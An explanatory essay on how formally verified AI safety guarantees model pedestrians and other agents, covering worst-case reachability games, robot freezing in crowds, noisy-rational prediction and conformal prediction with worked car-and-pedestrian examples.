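# Predicting humans and other agents inside a formally verified world model

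## What a safety guarantee assumes about other agents

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system behaves as its designers require. Chip makers use it routinely, and programmers use it to find bugs and security holes. The proof applies to a mathematical description of the system and its surroundings. A memory chip's surroundings are easy to describe because signals arrive on known wires within known limits. A car, a trading program or a household robot works among people, firms and other machines, so its description has to cover what they may do. There is no settled way to describe that behavior mathematically.

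*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gave the plan to put advanced AI systems under guarantees of this kind its general form. The plan combines three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* formally defines which outcomes are acceptable. A *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it fails to. The world model is needed because safety depends on outcomes. Without one, a verifier can only check how outputs relate to inputs, so it can't check a requirement like "never injure anyone", which depends on what the outputs cause.

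Two further terms are useful. The *agent model* is the part of the world model that covers what another person, institution or machine may do. The system's *policy* is the rule by which it chooses its actions. The guarantee then has a simple form:

> For every behaviour in set B, policy P meets specification S.

The designers choose P and write S, but B is a claim about people they do not control. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes the verifier's inputs in much the same way, as a system, an environment and a property, and lists modelling the environment first among five challenges for verifying AI.

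### A car and a pedestrian

Suppose a car drives down a street and passes a pedestrian at sideways distance g. If the pedestrian moves towards the car's path, the car reacts after 0.5 s, holding its speed v in the meantime, and then brakes at 6 m/s² until it stands still. (Both figures are illustrative.) With v in metres per second, the time and distance it needs to stop are

$$t_{stop} = 0.5 + \frac{v}{6}, \qquad d_{stop} = 0.5\,v + \frac{v^2}{12}.$$

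At 30 km/h that comes to 1.9 seconds and 10 metres; at 50 km/h, 2.8 seconds and 23 metres.

The specification S is "no contact while the car is moving". Roboticists call this passive safety, and Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, formalize it as the condition that if the robot's speed is not zero, its distance to every obstacle is greater than zero. A specification that forbade all contact would be unprovable, because no policy can stop a freely moving person from walking into a parked car. However, S still allows a car to brake to a halt where a cyclist can no longer avoid it. Mitsch and colleagues also prove a stricter version, in which the robot leaves others enough room to stop, but that proof needs assumptions about how fast the others react and how hard they can brake.

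That leaves B, the set of paths the pedestrian might take while the car is stopping. S holds if no path in B covers the distance g within t_stop. Designers could let B contain only paths along the pavement, every path at walking pace, or every path at a sprint. If B contains only paths along the pavement, the car may pass within a hand's breadth of the pedestrian at full speed. If B includes every path at a sprint, the car needs a wide gap or a low speed. The mathematics can be correct in all three cases, but the guarantees differ greatly in how much protection they give the pedestrian.

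### Sound models, exact models and vacuous guarantees

Write R for the set of everything the pedestrian might really do. An exact model has B = R. A *sound* model (also called a conservative over-approximation) only needs B to contain R, so it may include plenty of behaviour that never happens. The inference from a sound model is short:

1. P meets S for every behaviour in B.
2. Every behaviour in R is also in B.
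3. So P meets S whatever the pedestrian really does.

A model of pedestrians can be sound without predicting their behaviour accurately. A model that allows them to move at up to 15 m/s in any direction is sound because no human has ever run that fast, though it is an absurd description of people on a pavement. Dalrymple and colleagues apply the same idea to physics, requiring every step the real system can take to have a counterpart in the simplified one. They ask for this conservative over-approximation wherever feasible, for all effects relevant to the specification.

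If B includes impossible behavior, the car is more cautious than it needs to be, but if B omits behavior that can occur, the car may hit someone even though the theorem is still true. More generally, *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) describes how an inaccurate predicted future can make an unsafe action appear acceptable. I expect the damage to be worst when designers also tune the policy for performance, because a car that saves time by passing close will pass as close as B permits.

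The proof cannot reveal such a gap. Mitsch and colleagues write that formal verification "cannot show whether or not the model is realistic".

Making B very large risks a *vacuous guarantee*, which is true but useless, either because it permits no useful action or because its bound is too weak to matter. A car that must allow for pedestrians at 15 m/s can hardly move in a street with people in it. Seshia and colleagues expect a similar problem in rush-hour traffic. Over-approximate models worked well for device drivers and for the protocols that keep a processor's memory caches consistent. In traffic, they argue, it may be impossible even to list the variables that matter, and a model loose enough to be sound would produce a great many spurious bug reports, meaning counterexamples that could never occur. One remedy is to prove usefulness as well as safety. Mitsch and colleagues do this for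 their robot, showing that under stated conditions it can still reach its goal and pass an intersection.

### Sets and probabilities

B is a set of behaviours with no probabilities attached. Computer scientists call this *nondeterminism*, which is easy to confuse with randomness. If stepping off the kerb is in B, the car must cope with it on every pass, however rarely people do it. A probabilistic model would assign it a probability, say 1 in 10,000 per pass, and the verifier would return a risk instead of a yes or no. This lets the car drive faster, but the result depends on that probability being right. The nondeterministic result only requires B to be large enough to include what people actually do.

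The formal definition in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* allows a mixture of probabilistic and worst-case assumptions. For each state and action, the world model returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. If the set has one member, the model is an ordinary probabilistic one. If designers know only that the chance of a person stepping out is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, the set covers that whole range, and a sound verifier must use the worst value for the specification, here 1 in 1,000.

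Accurate prediction does not by itself provide the set of possible behaviours that a safety guarantee assumes for other agents. In *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, Zou (2026) points out that learned world models predict likely futures well, but the assumptions, uncertainty bounds and limits on admissible behaviour are often outside the model. A network that correctly predicts what nearly every pedestrian will do in the next two seconds may still not specify what the remaining pedestrians could do.

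### What the proposal concedes about people

Dalrymple and colleagues write that the world model will probably have to include human behaviour in many cases. They doubt that anyone can build a model of people that is both interpretable and highly accurate, and note that such a model would itself amount to an artificial general intelligence, which would largely defeat the purpose of using it as a safety component.

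Their solution is nondeterminism. The world model may assign each person a set of possible behaviours, some of which may themselves be random, and the verifier must then check the specification against every combination. Such a model stays readable because it does not include explanations of people's behaviour. For example, an auditor can understand and dispute the sentence "The pedestrian moves at no more than 3 m/s".

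"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models on a scale from 0, where assumptions are hidden in the training data, to 5, where the specification holds across all possible worlds and no world model is needed. One system can mix levels. The paper suggests that designers might treat a system's sensors at level 5 but will not be able to treat social phenomena as rigorously. It therefore acknowledges that some parts of the model will be weaker than others, which leaves open how much the weaker parts limit the safety guarantee.

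### The weakest-link argument

A pessimistic answer is that it costs nearly everything. The argument has five premises:

1. A proof is no stronger than its weakest assumption.
2. Engineers can measure physical limits and bound them tightly.
3. Nobody can do the same for what people choose to do.
4. Other agents respond to the system, so a change of policy can change their behaviour.
5. Some of them look for whatever the model leaves out, and exploit it.

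If all five hold, confidence in the whole guarantee cannot exceed confidence in the agent model, however good the rest of the proof is.

The argument matters more as proofs become easier to produce. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the British research agency ARIA explained that it had dropped plans to fund a dedicated machine-learning team for its verification programme because it expected general-purpose models to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. Six months later Ammann wrote in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis, that as proof search scales up, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", and better provers do not correct a bad B.

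Still, every one of the premises is open to some dispute.

The premise about weakest assumptions is close to a truism when a proof needs all its assumptions at once. Things can even be worse than it suggests, because errors accumulate. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound: if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a policy proved safe in the model is safe in the world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Take a car that makes ten decisions a second and an agent model that fails once in a thousand steps. After 100 seconds the bound has fallen to 37 per cent. (The car may well do better, since many modelling errors are harmless, but the proof no longer shows it.)

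Redundancy can make a safety guarantee less dependent on any one component. In the same paper, two independent components that each fail at most once in n uses fail together at most once in n² uses. If a car stays safe when *either* the pedestrian keeps to the pavement *or* the car stops in time, its safety does not depend on the pedestrian's choice alone. The benefit depends on how independent the two safeguards are, and fog can impair the car's sensors and the pedestrian's sight at the same time.

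Another reply is to monitor the assumptions. Seshia and colleagues want designers to find assumptions that are sufficient for the proof and that the system can check as it runs. Dalrymple and colleagues add a trustworthy backup controller that takes over when a check fails, since nobody can safely switch off a moving car's controller. Monitoring works better for some assumptions than others. A car can detect rain and slow down well before it needs to brake, but it can't detect that a pedestrian has left the pavement until it happens, and by then the 0.5 seconds have already started.

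Physical limits are less fixed than the argument implies. Brakes that can slow a car at 6 m/s² on dry asphalt cannot do so on ice. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) mentions structural fatigue and thermal deformation as changes that can undermine a control guarantee after it has been established. But it is well documented where physical theories stop working, and Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, makes this the main contrast with theories of the social world. Newtonian dynamics, for example, is known to hold at speeds far below that of light. A theory in psychology or economics usually has unclear limits, has been compared with data less systematically, and may well imply that behaviour is unpredictable. On this view, the looseness of an agent model's bounds is a smaller problem than the fact that nobody can tell when they have stopped applying.

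The most important claim is that nobody can bound choice, and it is ambiguous. Pedestrians have a top speed, so designers who cannot predict whether someone will step out can still bound how far they will get in two seconds, which is all the car's proof needs. It is harder to find a similar limit when the system gives financial advice or talks to a lonely user. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes a critic who asks how anyone would produce a "sound overapproximation of human psychology". Worden's fallback is to accept very broad probability distributions over what people might do and therefore forbid more actions, which replaces the problem of soundness with the problem of vacuity.

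People clearly respond to the system. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* observes that people's counteractions shift with a robot's trajectory, and Dalrymple and colleagues themselves warn that a car's test record may lose its value if drivers grow more aggressive around automated vehicles. This is a logical problem because the guarantee treats B as fixed before anyone chooses P. If people behave differently under a new policy, a set based on their behavior under the old one may no longer contain what they do. A broad B can still be adequate. If it already contains every path at running speed, it covers the pedestrian whether they run because they are distracted or because they have learned that the car always stops. Treating B as fixed is riskier when the set is narrow, and riskiest when the guarantee relies on probabilities.

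Adversaries matter for a similar reason. If a harmful behaviour lies outside B but people stumble on it only once in a million encounters, the gap may be tolerable. Someone who knows about the behaviour can use it every time, so its past frequency doesn't predict how often it will occur. Dalrymple and colleagues use this point against safety testing, where an attacker may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs, and it applies equally to an incomplete agent model. Its importance varies by domain. Few pedestrians want a car to hit them, although some might make one brake for fun. Attackers are a normal part of a computer network's surroundings, and designers there usually write a threat model, a list of what the attacker can and cannot do. The proof then covers every attack within those limits, but not attacks that rely on an ability the designers failed to list.

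## Worst-case models of other agents

A worst-case model of another agent allows every action within stated limits, including the most harmful. If the only limit on a pedestrian is a top speed, the proof has to cover a pedestrian who moves at that speed to get in front of the car.

### Where another agent could be

The *forward reachable set* at time t contains every position an agent could occupy at that time under some permitted behaviour. For a pedestrian who can turn instantly and move at up to w metres per second, it is a disc of radius wt around their current position. With w = 2, the disc has a radius of 2 m after one second and 6 m after three. A car cannot turn on the spot, so its set has a more complicated shape. *SPOT* (Koschi and Althoff) presents a tool that computes such sets for road traffic, covering full acceleration, full braking and any lane change that physical constraints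 permit.

A planner can then check whether the area its car will occupy ever overlaps the area that other road users might occupy. In *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, Althoff and Dolan (2014) guarantee safety if the two areas never overlap, and they tried the method on an automated car at Carnegie Mellon University. Koschi, Pek and colleagues point out that such a plan stays safe even when people depart from the most likely prediction, as long as the model includes what they do. The planner has to check every moment of the plan, because two vehicles can collide halfway through and be well apart at the end.

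Forward sets grow while the car's plan stays fixed, so they ignore the car's ability to brake when the pedestrian takes a first step towards the road. Allowing for the car's responses turns the problem into a game.

### Safety as a game

Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, describe the standard way to set this game up. Let x be the joint state of the two agents (their positions and speeds), a the car's control and b the other agent's action, so that the state changes at the rate f(x, a, b). Let ℓ(x) be a safety margin, such as the distance between the two, which is positive when they are apart and zero or negative when they collide. The car tries to keep the margin large and the other agent tries to make it small. If the game runs from time t to time 0, its value is

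$$\Phi(t,x)=\inf_{\gamma}\ \sup_{a(\cdot)}\ \min_{s\in[t,0]}\ \ell(x(s)).$$

Here γ is the other agent's strategy, a rule for responding to the car's controls. Φ is therefore the smallest margin during the game when both sides play as well as they can.

If Φ is positive, the car can avoid a collision whatever the other agent does within its limits. If Φ is zero or negative, the other agent can force a collision however the car responds.

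The definition gives the opponent a small advantage, since its strategy may depend on what the car is doing at that instant, though not on what the car will do later. Real people take time to react, but Bansal and colleagues explain that the advantage is there because one of the other agent's possible actions will happen to be the worst one against the control the car has chosen.

Φ solves the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation, which for this game reads

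$$\frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial t}+\min\Big\{0,\ \max_{a}\min_{b}\ \nabla\Phi\cdot f(x,a,b)\Big\}=0,\qquad \Phi(0,x)=\ell(x).$$

The product ∇Φ·f is the rate at which the value changes as the state moves. The car picks a to make that rate as high as possible, and the other agent picks b to make it as low as possible. The outer minimum with zero prevents a later recovery from cancelling an earlier collision. A computer solves the equation backwards from the known margin at time 0, usually on a grid of states.

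The solution supplies a *safe set*, the states where Φ is positive, and also a fallback controller that keeps the car inside it:

$$a^*(t,x)=\arg\max_{a}\min_{b}\ \nabla\Phi\cdot f(x,a,b).$$

Any other software, including an unverified neural network, can drive while Φ is comfortably positive, and the fallback controller takes over as Φ approaches zero. Bansal and colleagues report an experiment in which a small quadrotor helicopter ran a learning algorithm under this kind of supervision without crashing, and retreated safely from a strong disturbance.

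### The pedestrian as an opponent

The car and the pedestrian make a game small enough to solve by hand. The car needs 0.5 + v/6 seconds to stop from speed v. A pedestrian at sideways distance g, moving at speed w, reaches its path after g/w seconds. The car has stopped by then if

$$0.5+\frac{v}{6}\le\frac{g}{w},\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad v\le 6\left(\frac{g}{w}-0.5\right).$$

| Gap g | Highest safe speed if w = 2 m/s | Highest safe speed if w = 4 m/s |
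|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 0 m/s | 0 m/s |
| 2 m | 3 m/s | 0 m/s |
| 3 m | 6 m/s | 1.5 m/s |

The highest of these speeds is only about 22 km/h. To pass at 30 km/h, the car needs a gap of 3.8 m if w = 2 and 7.6 m if w = 4.

The bound can be seen as a game whose payoff is the gap that remains when the car comes to rest. The game's value is Φ = g − w(0.5 + v/6), which is zero exactly at the speed limit above. Once the half-second reaction time is over, this becomes Φ = g − wv/6. Each second, a pedestrian who heads straight for the path reduces the gap by w metres. Full braking cuts the car's speed by 6 m/s in the same time, which adds 6 × w/6 = w metres to Φ. The two effects cancel, so Φ stays constant when both sides play their best, as the equation requires. Φ falls if the car brakes more gently and rises if the pedestrian moves more slowly. The fallback controller is therefore full braking, and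 the car must start to react before Φ drops below zero.

The bound is stricter than necessary in one respect, because it ignores how far ahead the pedestrian is. A car at 50 km/h stops in 23 metres, so it does not need to slow down yet for someone 40 metres ahead.

The result depends on w, which is an assumption about how fast people will move. Designers who set w = 2 are assuming that nobody near the road will run. The fastest sprinters exceed 12 m/s, but if designers used that figure, a car travelling at 30 km/h would need a gap of nearly 23 metres to pass anyone, and most streets are narrower than that.

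The proof for w = 2 does not cover a child who runs after a ball at 4 m/s. Suppose the car is passing 3 metres away at 6 m/s, the speed that the w = 2 column permits. The child reaches the car's path after 0.75 seconds, when the car has been braking for only a quarter of a second and is still moving at 4.5 m/s.

Designers can narrow the limits in other ways. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* aims to prove "legal safety", which means that the car never causes an accident, whatever other road users do within the traffic rules. Other schemes base their limits on what road users can reasonably expect of one another. These restrictions let the car drive faster, but each also excludes some things that people actually do.

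### The freezing robot problem

*Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes the "freezing robot" problem, which affects cautious planners in crowds. Once the surroundings pass a certain level of complexity, the planner rates every forward path as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours. People cross the same crowds every day, so a way through usually exists.

One explanation is that predictions are too vague. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) describes how the regions that nearby people might occupy grow until together they block every movement. This problem is especially severe for reachable sets. With w = 2, the bound above forbids any movement while somebody is within a metre. In a crowd of one person per square metre, about three people on average stand within a metre of any given point. If people were scattered at random,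 somebody would be that close to the robot about 96 per cent of the time.

Trautman and Krause thought that vague predictions were a secondary problem. Trautman's doctoral thesis, *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (2013), gives the full argument. The planner penalizes each route for its length and for collisions. Even with perfect predictions of where each person will walk, the penalty for the best route keeps rising as more people cross the same floor, because their paths use up the free space. Uncertainty about the paths can only raise the penalty further. Better predictions of each person therefore postpone freezing but cannot prevent it in a dense enough crowd.

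What gets people through is that others make room for them. Trautman and Krause call this joint collision avoidance, and a planner that predicts each person separately leaves it out. (The "perfect" predictions in the argument are perfect only for people who ignore the robot. A prediction that was right about how people respond to the robot would include the gaps they open for it.)

Their solution was a joint probability distribution over the paths of all the people and the robot. It starts from separate predictions for each person, then lowers the probability of any combination of paths in which two come close together. The robot follows its own path from the most probable combination.

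Trautman tested the idea on overhead video of a doorway at ETH Zurich, picking moments when people were cutting through a crowd. In each of ten runs, the planners received the same start and goal as a real pedestrian in the recording. The planner that predicted people separately took a longer path than the joint planner every time, by about 9 per cent on average, and its paths were about 6 per cent longer than the pedestrians'. Despite the longer paths, in two of the runs it passed closer to somebody than the safety threshold of a shoulder's width.

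This is fairly weak evidence about robots among people. The people in the video could not react to a simulated robot, and the joint planner used a gap that a person had already opened. The test therefore measured only whether a planner would predict that people would make room. When planners failed, they took detours rather than freezing.

In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues (2013) later tested a real robot in the lunchtime crowd of a cafeteria at the California Institute of Technology. Over about three months, they collected 488 runs in which the robot, roughly the size of a human torso, tried to travel six metres across the room. An operator stayed within a few metres and stopped the robot if it came within a metre of somebody and neither was making progress towards avoiding the other. Runs stopped this way counted as unsafe.

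| Planner | Runs | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts each person separately | 126 | 63% |
| Models cooperation | 89 | 28% |
| Models cooperation and people's likely destinations | 108 | 19% |

The planner without cooperation tended to creep along the walls to stay out of people's way, but the robot could not steer precisely enough to do that safely. All three planners failed consistently above 0.8 people per square metre.

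Trautman and colleagues also tried a simple reactive planner, which steered the robot straight toward the goal and predicted people's movements only half a second ahead, the time the robot needed to stop from full speed. The planner was always safe, but above 0.55 people per square metre the robot stopped moving forward and waited for the crowd to thin out.

One of the planners without cooperation used only each person's most probable path, and the other, a reactive planner, accepted any speed with a low enough estimated probability of collision. Neither used a worst-case model, which would have to include these predicted paths and many others, and so would leave the robot even less space over the same look-ahead time.

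### Whether people make room for robots

*TASC* (November 2026) still attributes freezing to planners that do not model how people make room. The evidence on how much people make room is more mixed.

Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*, had 80 people work in pairs to build towers of blocks while a robot crossed the same 3.5-metre-square workspace. They scored how much the people and the robot each did to avoid a coming collision, with negative scores for moving towards one. People did less than the robot at both sites, scoring 0.02 against its 0.18 in Toulouse and −0.04 against 0.03 in Michigan, where the robot was much smaller. People in Michigan were therefore, on average, not cooperating at all. The two planners that modelled cooperation gave no clear gain in productivity. A robot that ignored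 people did better than either, although people found it less comfortable to be around than the better of the two. It moved at no more than 0.3 m/s, which presumably made it easy to walk around.

Assuming cooperation does not always prevent freezing. In ORCA, a widely used method, each agent takes half the responsibility for avoiding a collision. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal, 2026) tested ORCA in a simulated arena three metres square, giving it everyone's exact position and velocity. With 11 pedestrians, the robot reached its goal without a collision in 95 per cent of episodes. With 21 (2.33 per square metre), that fell to 75 per cent, and the robot spent more of its time frozen. A policy that Zhang and colleagues trained by trial and error succeeded in 86 per cent of episodes with 21 pedestrians and was frozen less than 1 per cent of the time, but it comes with no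 proof.

Other researchers have looked for ways through a crowd that depend less on pedestrians' cooperation. *Frozone* (2020) is designed to reduce freezing in crowds of up to one person per square metre without assuming any cooperation. In *HiCrowd* (2026), Zhu, Yang and colleagues had a robot follow pedestrians who were already going its way. This reduced freezing both in tests with recorded crowds and in a simulation where people reacted to the robot.

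A cooperation model excludes some behaviours from a safety proof. If the proof assumes that people step aside, it does not cover someone who keeps walking, as many of the participants in Michigan did. Cooperation is a safer assumption for choosing a route than for guaranteeing that nobody gets hurt. A planner can choose a route that depends on a gap opening, while a separate worst-case check ensures that the robot can still stop if the gap doesn't open.

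### Arguments for and against

Worst-case models need very little data. Designers have to justify a limit such as w, but they don't have to estimate how often pedestrians step out, which varies by street and time of day.

They also hold when people adapt within the limits. In the game, the opponent can watch the car and respond at once, so the bound on v holds whatever people infer from the car's movements, though not if an attacker finds a way outside the limits.

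This robustness applies to safety but not to the robot's progress toward its goal. Someone who learns that a robot always gives way can block it for as long as they like. In the Caltech cafeteria, one customer noticed the robot turning on the spot to look for a clear path and kept moving to stay in front of it.

The main objection to worst-case models is that their bounds can be too loose to be useful. In an example from *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Pedestrians Using Behavior Modes* (2023), one pedestrian on a zebra crossing holds up two automated cars because the set of places the pedestrian might go is much too large. The paper uses recorded trajectories to compute a tighter set for the pedestrian's current behavior. This gives up part of the advantage of a worst-case model, because the guarantee now depends on data about how people behave.

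A better reply is that the car does not need to be safe against everything a pedestrian could do during its whole journey. It only needs to be able to stop. The procedure works like this:

1. The car starts from a standstill, where it already satisfies the requirement of no contact while moving.
2. Before each short stretch of driving, the verifier checks that stretch, followed by a full stop, against everywhere other people could get to in the meantime.
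3. If the check succeeds, the car drives the stretch. If it fails, the car carries out the stop that it verified in the previous round.

At every moment the car has a verified way to stop, so it is safe for the whole journey even though each check extends no more than a few seconds ahead. Each check also covers a much smaller area than a single check of the whole journey would. Over a ten-second drive, a pedestrian with w = 2 could be anywhere in a disc of radius 20 metres. A car moving at 3 m/s stops in one second, so each check needs a disc of radius only a little over 2 metres.

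A planner that looks only as far ahead as its stopping time can still get stuck, as the cafeteria's reactive planner did. The method also requires a safe place to stop. A car can usually stop in a side street, but stopping on a level crossing is dangerous, and an aeroplane in flight cannot stop at all.

The other common objection is the amount of computation required. A grid with 100 points for each variable has a million points for three variables and a trillion for six. Each extra pedestrian adds two position coordinates, which multiplies the grid's size by 10,000. Bansal and colleagues describe several ways to reduce the computation. One splits the system into smaller parts, which made exact results possible for a quadrotor model with ten variables. Another treats some variables as if an opponent controlled them, which gives a more cautious answer but keeps the guarantee. Faster hardware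 also helps, and *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (2026) presents a solver that runs in real time on a robot's own graphics processor.

If a car responds only by braking, the number of pedestrians matters much less than these figures suggest. Braking is the right response to every pedestrian, so the car can work out a speed limit for each one separately and obey the lowest. This method fails when the car swerves, because swerving away from one pedestrian may take it towards another. The proof then has to consider all the pedestrians together.

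## Probabilistic models of human behaviour

People on a pavement could step into the road at any moment, but hardly any of them do. A worst-case model does not account for how rarely this happens, whereas a *behavioural model* assigns probabilities to people's possible actions, using data or a theory of how people choose. These probabilities are much harder for designers to check than a person's top speed.

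### Noisy-rational choice

One widely used theory treats people as roughly sensible. Suppose a person in situation x can take various actions u, and Q(x, u) measures how well each action serves their aims. The *noisy-rational* model makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(βQ):

$$P(u\mid x)=\frac{e^{\beta Q(x,u)}}{\sum_{u'}e^{\beta Q(x,u')}}.$$

The model gives better actions higher probability, but no action is impossible. The number β controls how strongly an action's probability depends on how good it is. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the probability of choosing the best action approaches 1.

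Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, applied the formula to people walking to a known destination, who prefer shorter walks. Take a pedestrian heading for a shop door 10 metres away, and allow only two actions: a one-metre step straight ahead, or a one-metre step sideways into the road. Going straight makes the whole walk 10 metres. Stepping sideways first makes it 1 + √101, or about 11.05 metres. The gap in value is 1.05, so

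$$P(\text{sideways})=\frac{1}{1+e^{1.05\,\beta}}.$$

| β | Probability of stepping into the road |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.05 | 49% |
| 1 | 26% |
| 10 | about 1 in 36,000 |

Once designers have chosen Q, they have only one number, β, left to fit, so the model needs little data. But Q is their guess about what people want. A pedestrian may sensibly cross the street to meet a friend who is waving from the other side, yet with β = 10, a model that leaves out the friend gives crossing a probability of 1 in 36,000. Designers can add more psychology to the model. *Modelling Pedestrian-Vehicle Interaction for Autonomous Vehicles* (Wang, 2026) treats pedestrians as making the best choices that noisy eyesight allows, and reproduces how their decisions to cross depend on a car's speed and time to arrival. This explains some apparent mistakes, but it doesn't correct for motives missing from Q, such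 as meeting a friend.

### Noticing when a person stops fitting the model

Fisac and colleagues treat β as a measure of how well the model describes the person in front of the robot, and estimate it while the robot runs. This is *confidence-aware prediction*. The robot keeps about ten candidate values of β, each with a weight b(β), and updates the weights by Bayes' rule after every observed action:

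$$b_{\text{new}}(\beta)\ \propto\ P(u\mid x;\beta)\;b_{\text{old}}(\beta).$$

For example, the robot might consider only two candidate values of β, 0.05 and 10, and give them equal weight at the start. For simplicity, the door is treated as 10 metres away at every step. If the pedestrian takes five steps straight ahead, the weight on β = 10 rises to 97 per cent, and the forecast probability of a sideways step falls to 1.7 per cent. If the pedestrian then steps sideways, the weight on β = 10 falls to 0.2 per cent, and the probability that the next step is sideways rises to 49 per cent. One surprising step is enough to widen the forecast, so the robot plans a path that leaves more room.

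Nearly all of that 1.7 per cent comes from the small weight still on β = 0.05. After fifty straight steps, almost none of that weight would be left, and the forecast probability of a sideways step would return to about 1 in 36,000. Fisac and colleagues prevent this by letting the weights move back towards equal values between observations, so that old evidence counts for less.

They tested the method on 48 recorded walks by 16 people, replaying each walk while a simulated quadcopter crossed the same space. The planner rejected any point on its path where the estimated collision probability was above 1 per cent. For comparison, they ran one version with β fixed at 0.05 and another with β fixed at 10.

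In the first set-up, people walked straight to a goal in the robot's model, and all three versions did about equally well. In the second, people walked around a coffee spill that was missing from the model. The adaptive version almost always kept a safe distance and finished sooner, while both fixed versions came closer to the person. In the third, people visited two goals in the model and then headed for one that was not in it. The adaptive version was several seconds faster but no safer. The evidence for a safety benefit therefore comes from one set-up with 16 walks.

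The method also has limits that a larger test would not remove. The forecast widens only after the first surprising step, which may be the one that puts the pedestrian in front of the car. The model also assumes that people don't react to the robot, and a test on recorded people can't check this assumption because people in a recording can't react to the robot.

The 1 per cent figure can also understate the risk, because the planner uses the chance of a collision at a plan's riskiest moment as its estimate for the whole plan. The chance of a collision at some point during the plan is at least that high. If a plan contained ten moments with independent risks of 1 per cent, the true total would be 9.6 per cent and the estimate would still be 1 per cent. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is optimistic, but point out that the risks at neighbouring moments largely overlap, because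 people move continuously, and that the robot keeps replanning. Those are good reasons to expect the robot to fly safely, but a proof needs an upper limit on the risk, and the planner's estimate gives only a lower limit.

### Conformal prediction

Learned trajectory predictors do not use a theory of how people make choices. A neural network trains on recordings of people moving, then predicts the next few seconds of someone's path from the last few, without indicating how reliable the prediction is. Wang notes that such models predict well but are opaque, and depend heavily on how much data they have and how representative it is.

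*Conformal prediction* adds that information by using past prediction errors to draw a region around the forecast. The usual version, *split* conformal prediction, works like this:

1. Train the predictor on one set of recordings, then leave it unchanged.
2. Run it on N further encounters, the *calibration set*, and record the error in each: the distance between where the person went and where the predictor put them.
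3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
4. Choose the acceptable failure rate α, and let C be the k-th smallest error, where k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉. (The brackets mean rounding up.)
5. In the next encounter, draw a circle of radius C around the predicted position.

The circle contains the person with probability at least 1 − α if the next encounter comes from the same source as the calibration set and is independent of it. Nothing then distinguishes the new error from the N calibration errors, so it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all N + 1. The probability that it is no larger than the k-th smallest calibration error is therefore k/(N + 1), or slightly more if there are ties. The formula in step 4 gives the smallest k that makes this probability at least 1 − α.

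With N = 99 calibration encounters and α = 0.1, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90. If the 90th smallest error is 0.8 metres, a circle of that radius around the predicted position will contain the next pedestrian 90 per cent of the time. With only eight encounters, k is 9 but there is no ninth error, so the data cannot support a 90 per cent claim, however accurate the predictions were.

The argument makes no assumption about the predictor. A poor one still gets its 90 per cent, with a bigger circle.

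A planner needs circles that show where people will be throughout its plan, not just at one moment. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (2022), which put conformal regions inside a robot's planner, divides the acceptable failure rate among the time steps. With 20 steps and α = 0.1, each step may fail only 0.5 per cent of the time, which requires at least 199 calibration encounters and may make the circles larger than necessary. A neater solution is to record only the largest error from each encounter, so that one ranking of the errors covers the entire path. *JEPA-Shield* (2026) does this after scaling the errors so that distant moments, which are harder to predict, don't dominate.

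### What the 90 per cent covers

The guarantee holds on average over encounters like those in the calibration set. Suppose 5 per cent of pedestrians are children, and the circle misses 80 per cent of children and 6.3 per cent of adults. The overall failure rate is 0.05 × 80 + 0.95 × 6.3, or about 10 per cent. The guarantee still holds, but it gives a child in front of the car very little protection. Designers can calibrate separately for children if the car can recognise them and enough recordings of children are available.

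The coverage figure is also an average over calibration sets. Someone who happens to record 99 unusually predictable people will draw circles that are too small. With 99 encounters, the true coverage of a particular circle typically lies between about 87 and 93 per cent.

A person who leaves the circle is hit only if they also end up in the car's way. Even so, if a car passes 100 people a day, about ten of them would leave their circles daily at α = 0.1, so a safety case needs a much smaller α.

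The derivation fails if the next encounter comes from a different source. Errors recorded on quiet Sunday mornings, for example, are little help in predicting errors on Friday nights. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) handle changes with an outside cause, such as heavier traffic or poor visibility, partly by enlarging the circle. If every error under the new conditions can be paired with an error under the old ones that differs from it by at most r, then the new error is at most C + r whenever the old one is at most C. A circle of radius C + r therefore keeps the original guarantee.

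If r is large, the circles are too big to be useful. To keep r small, Rahaman and colleagues have the robot measure current conditions, such as traffic density. A generative model then produces synthetic prediction errors typical of those conditions, and the robot calibrates on them. r only has to cover the difference between the synthetic errors and real ones.

The test used a simulated two-lane corridor, where a vehicle had to get past two moving agents in ten environments that differed increasingly from the original. A planner calibrated once, on the original conditions, frequently violated the safety limit when it had to commit to its whole plan at the start. Synthetic errors without the extra margin also led to violations. With the margin, the planner met the target of 90 per cent coverage in all ten environments and was almost perfectly safe. Replanning at every step prevented many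 collisions even when the circles failed.

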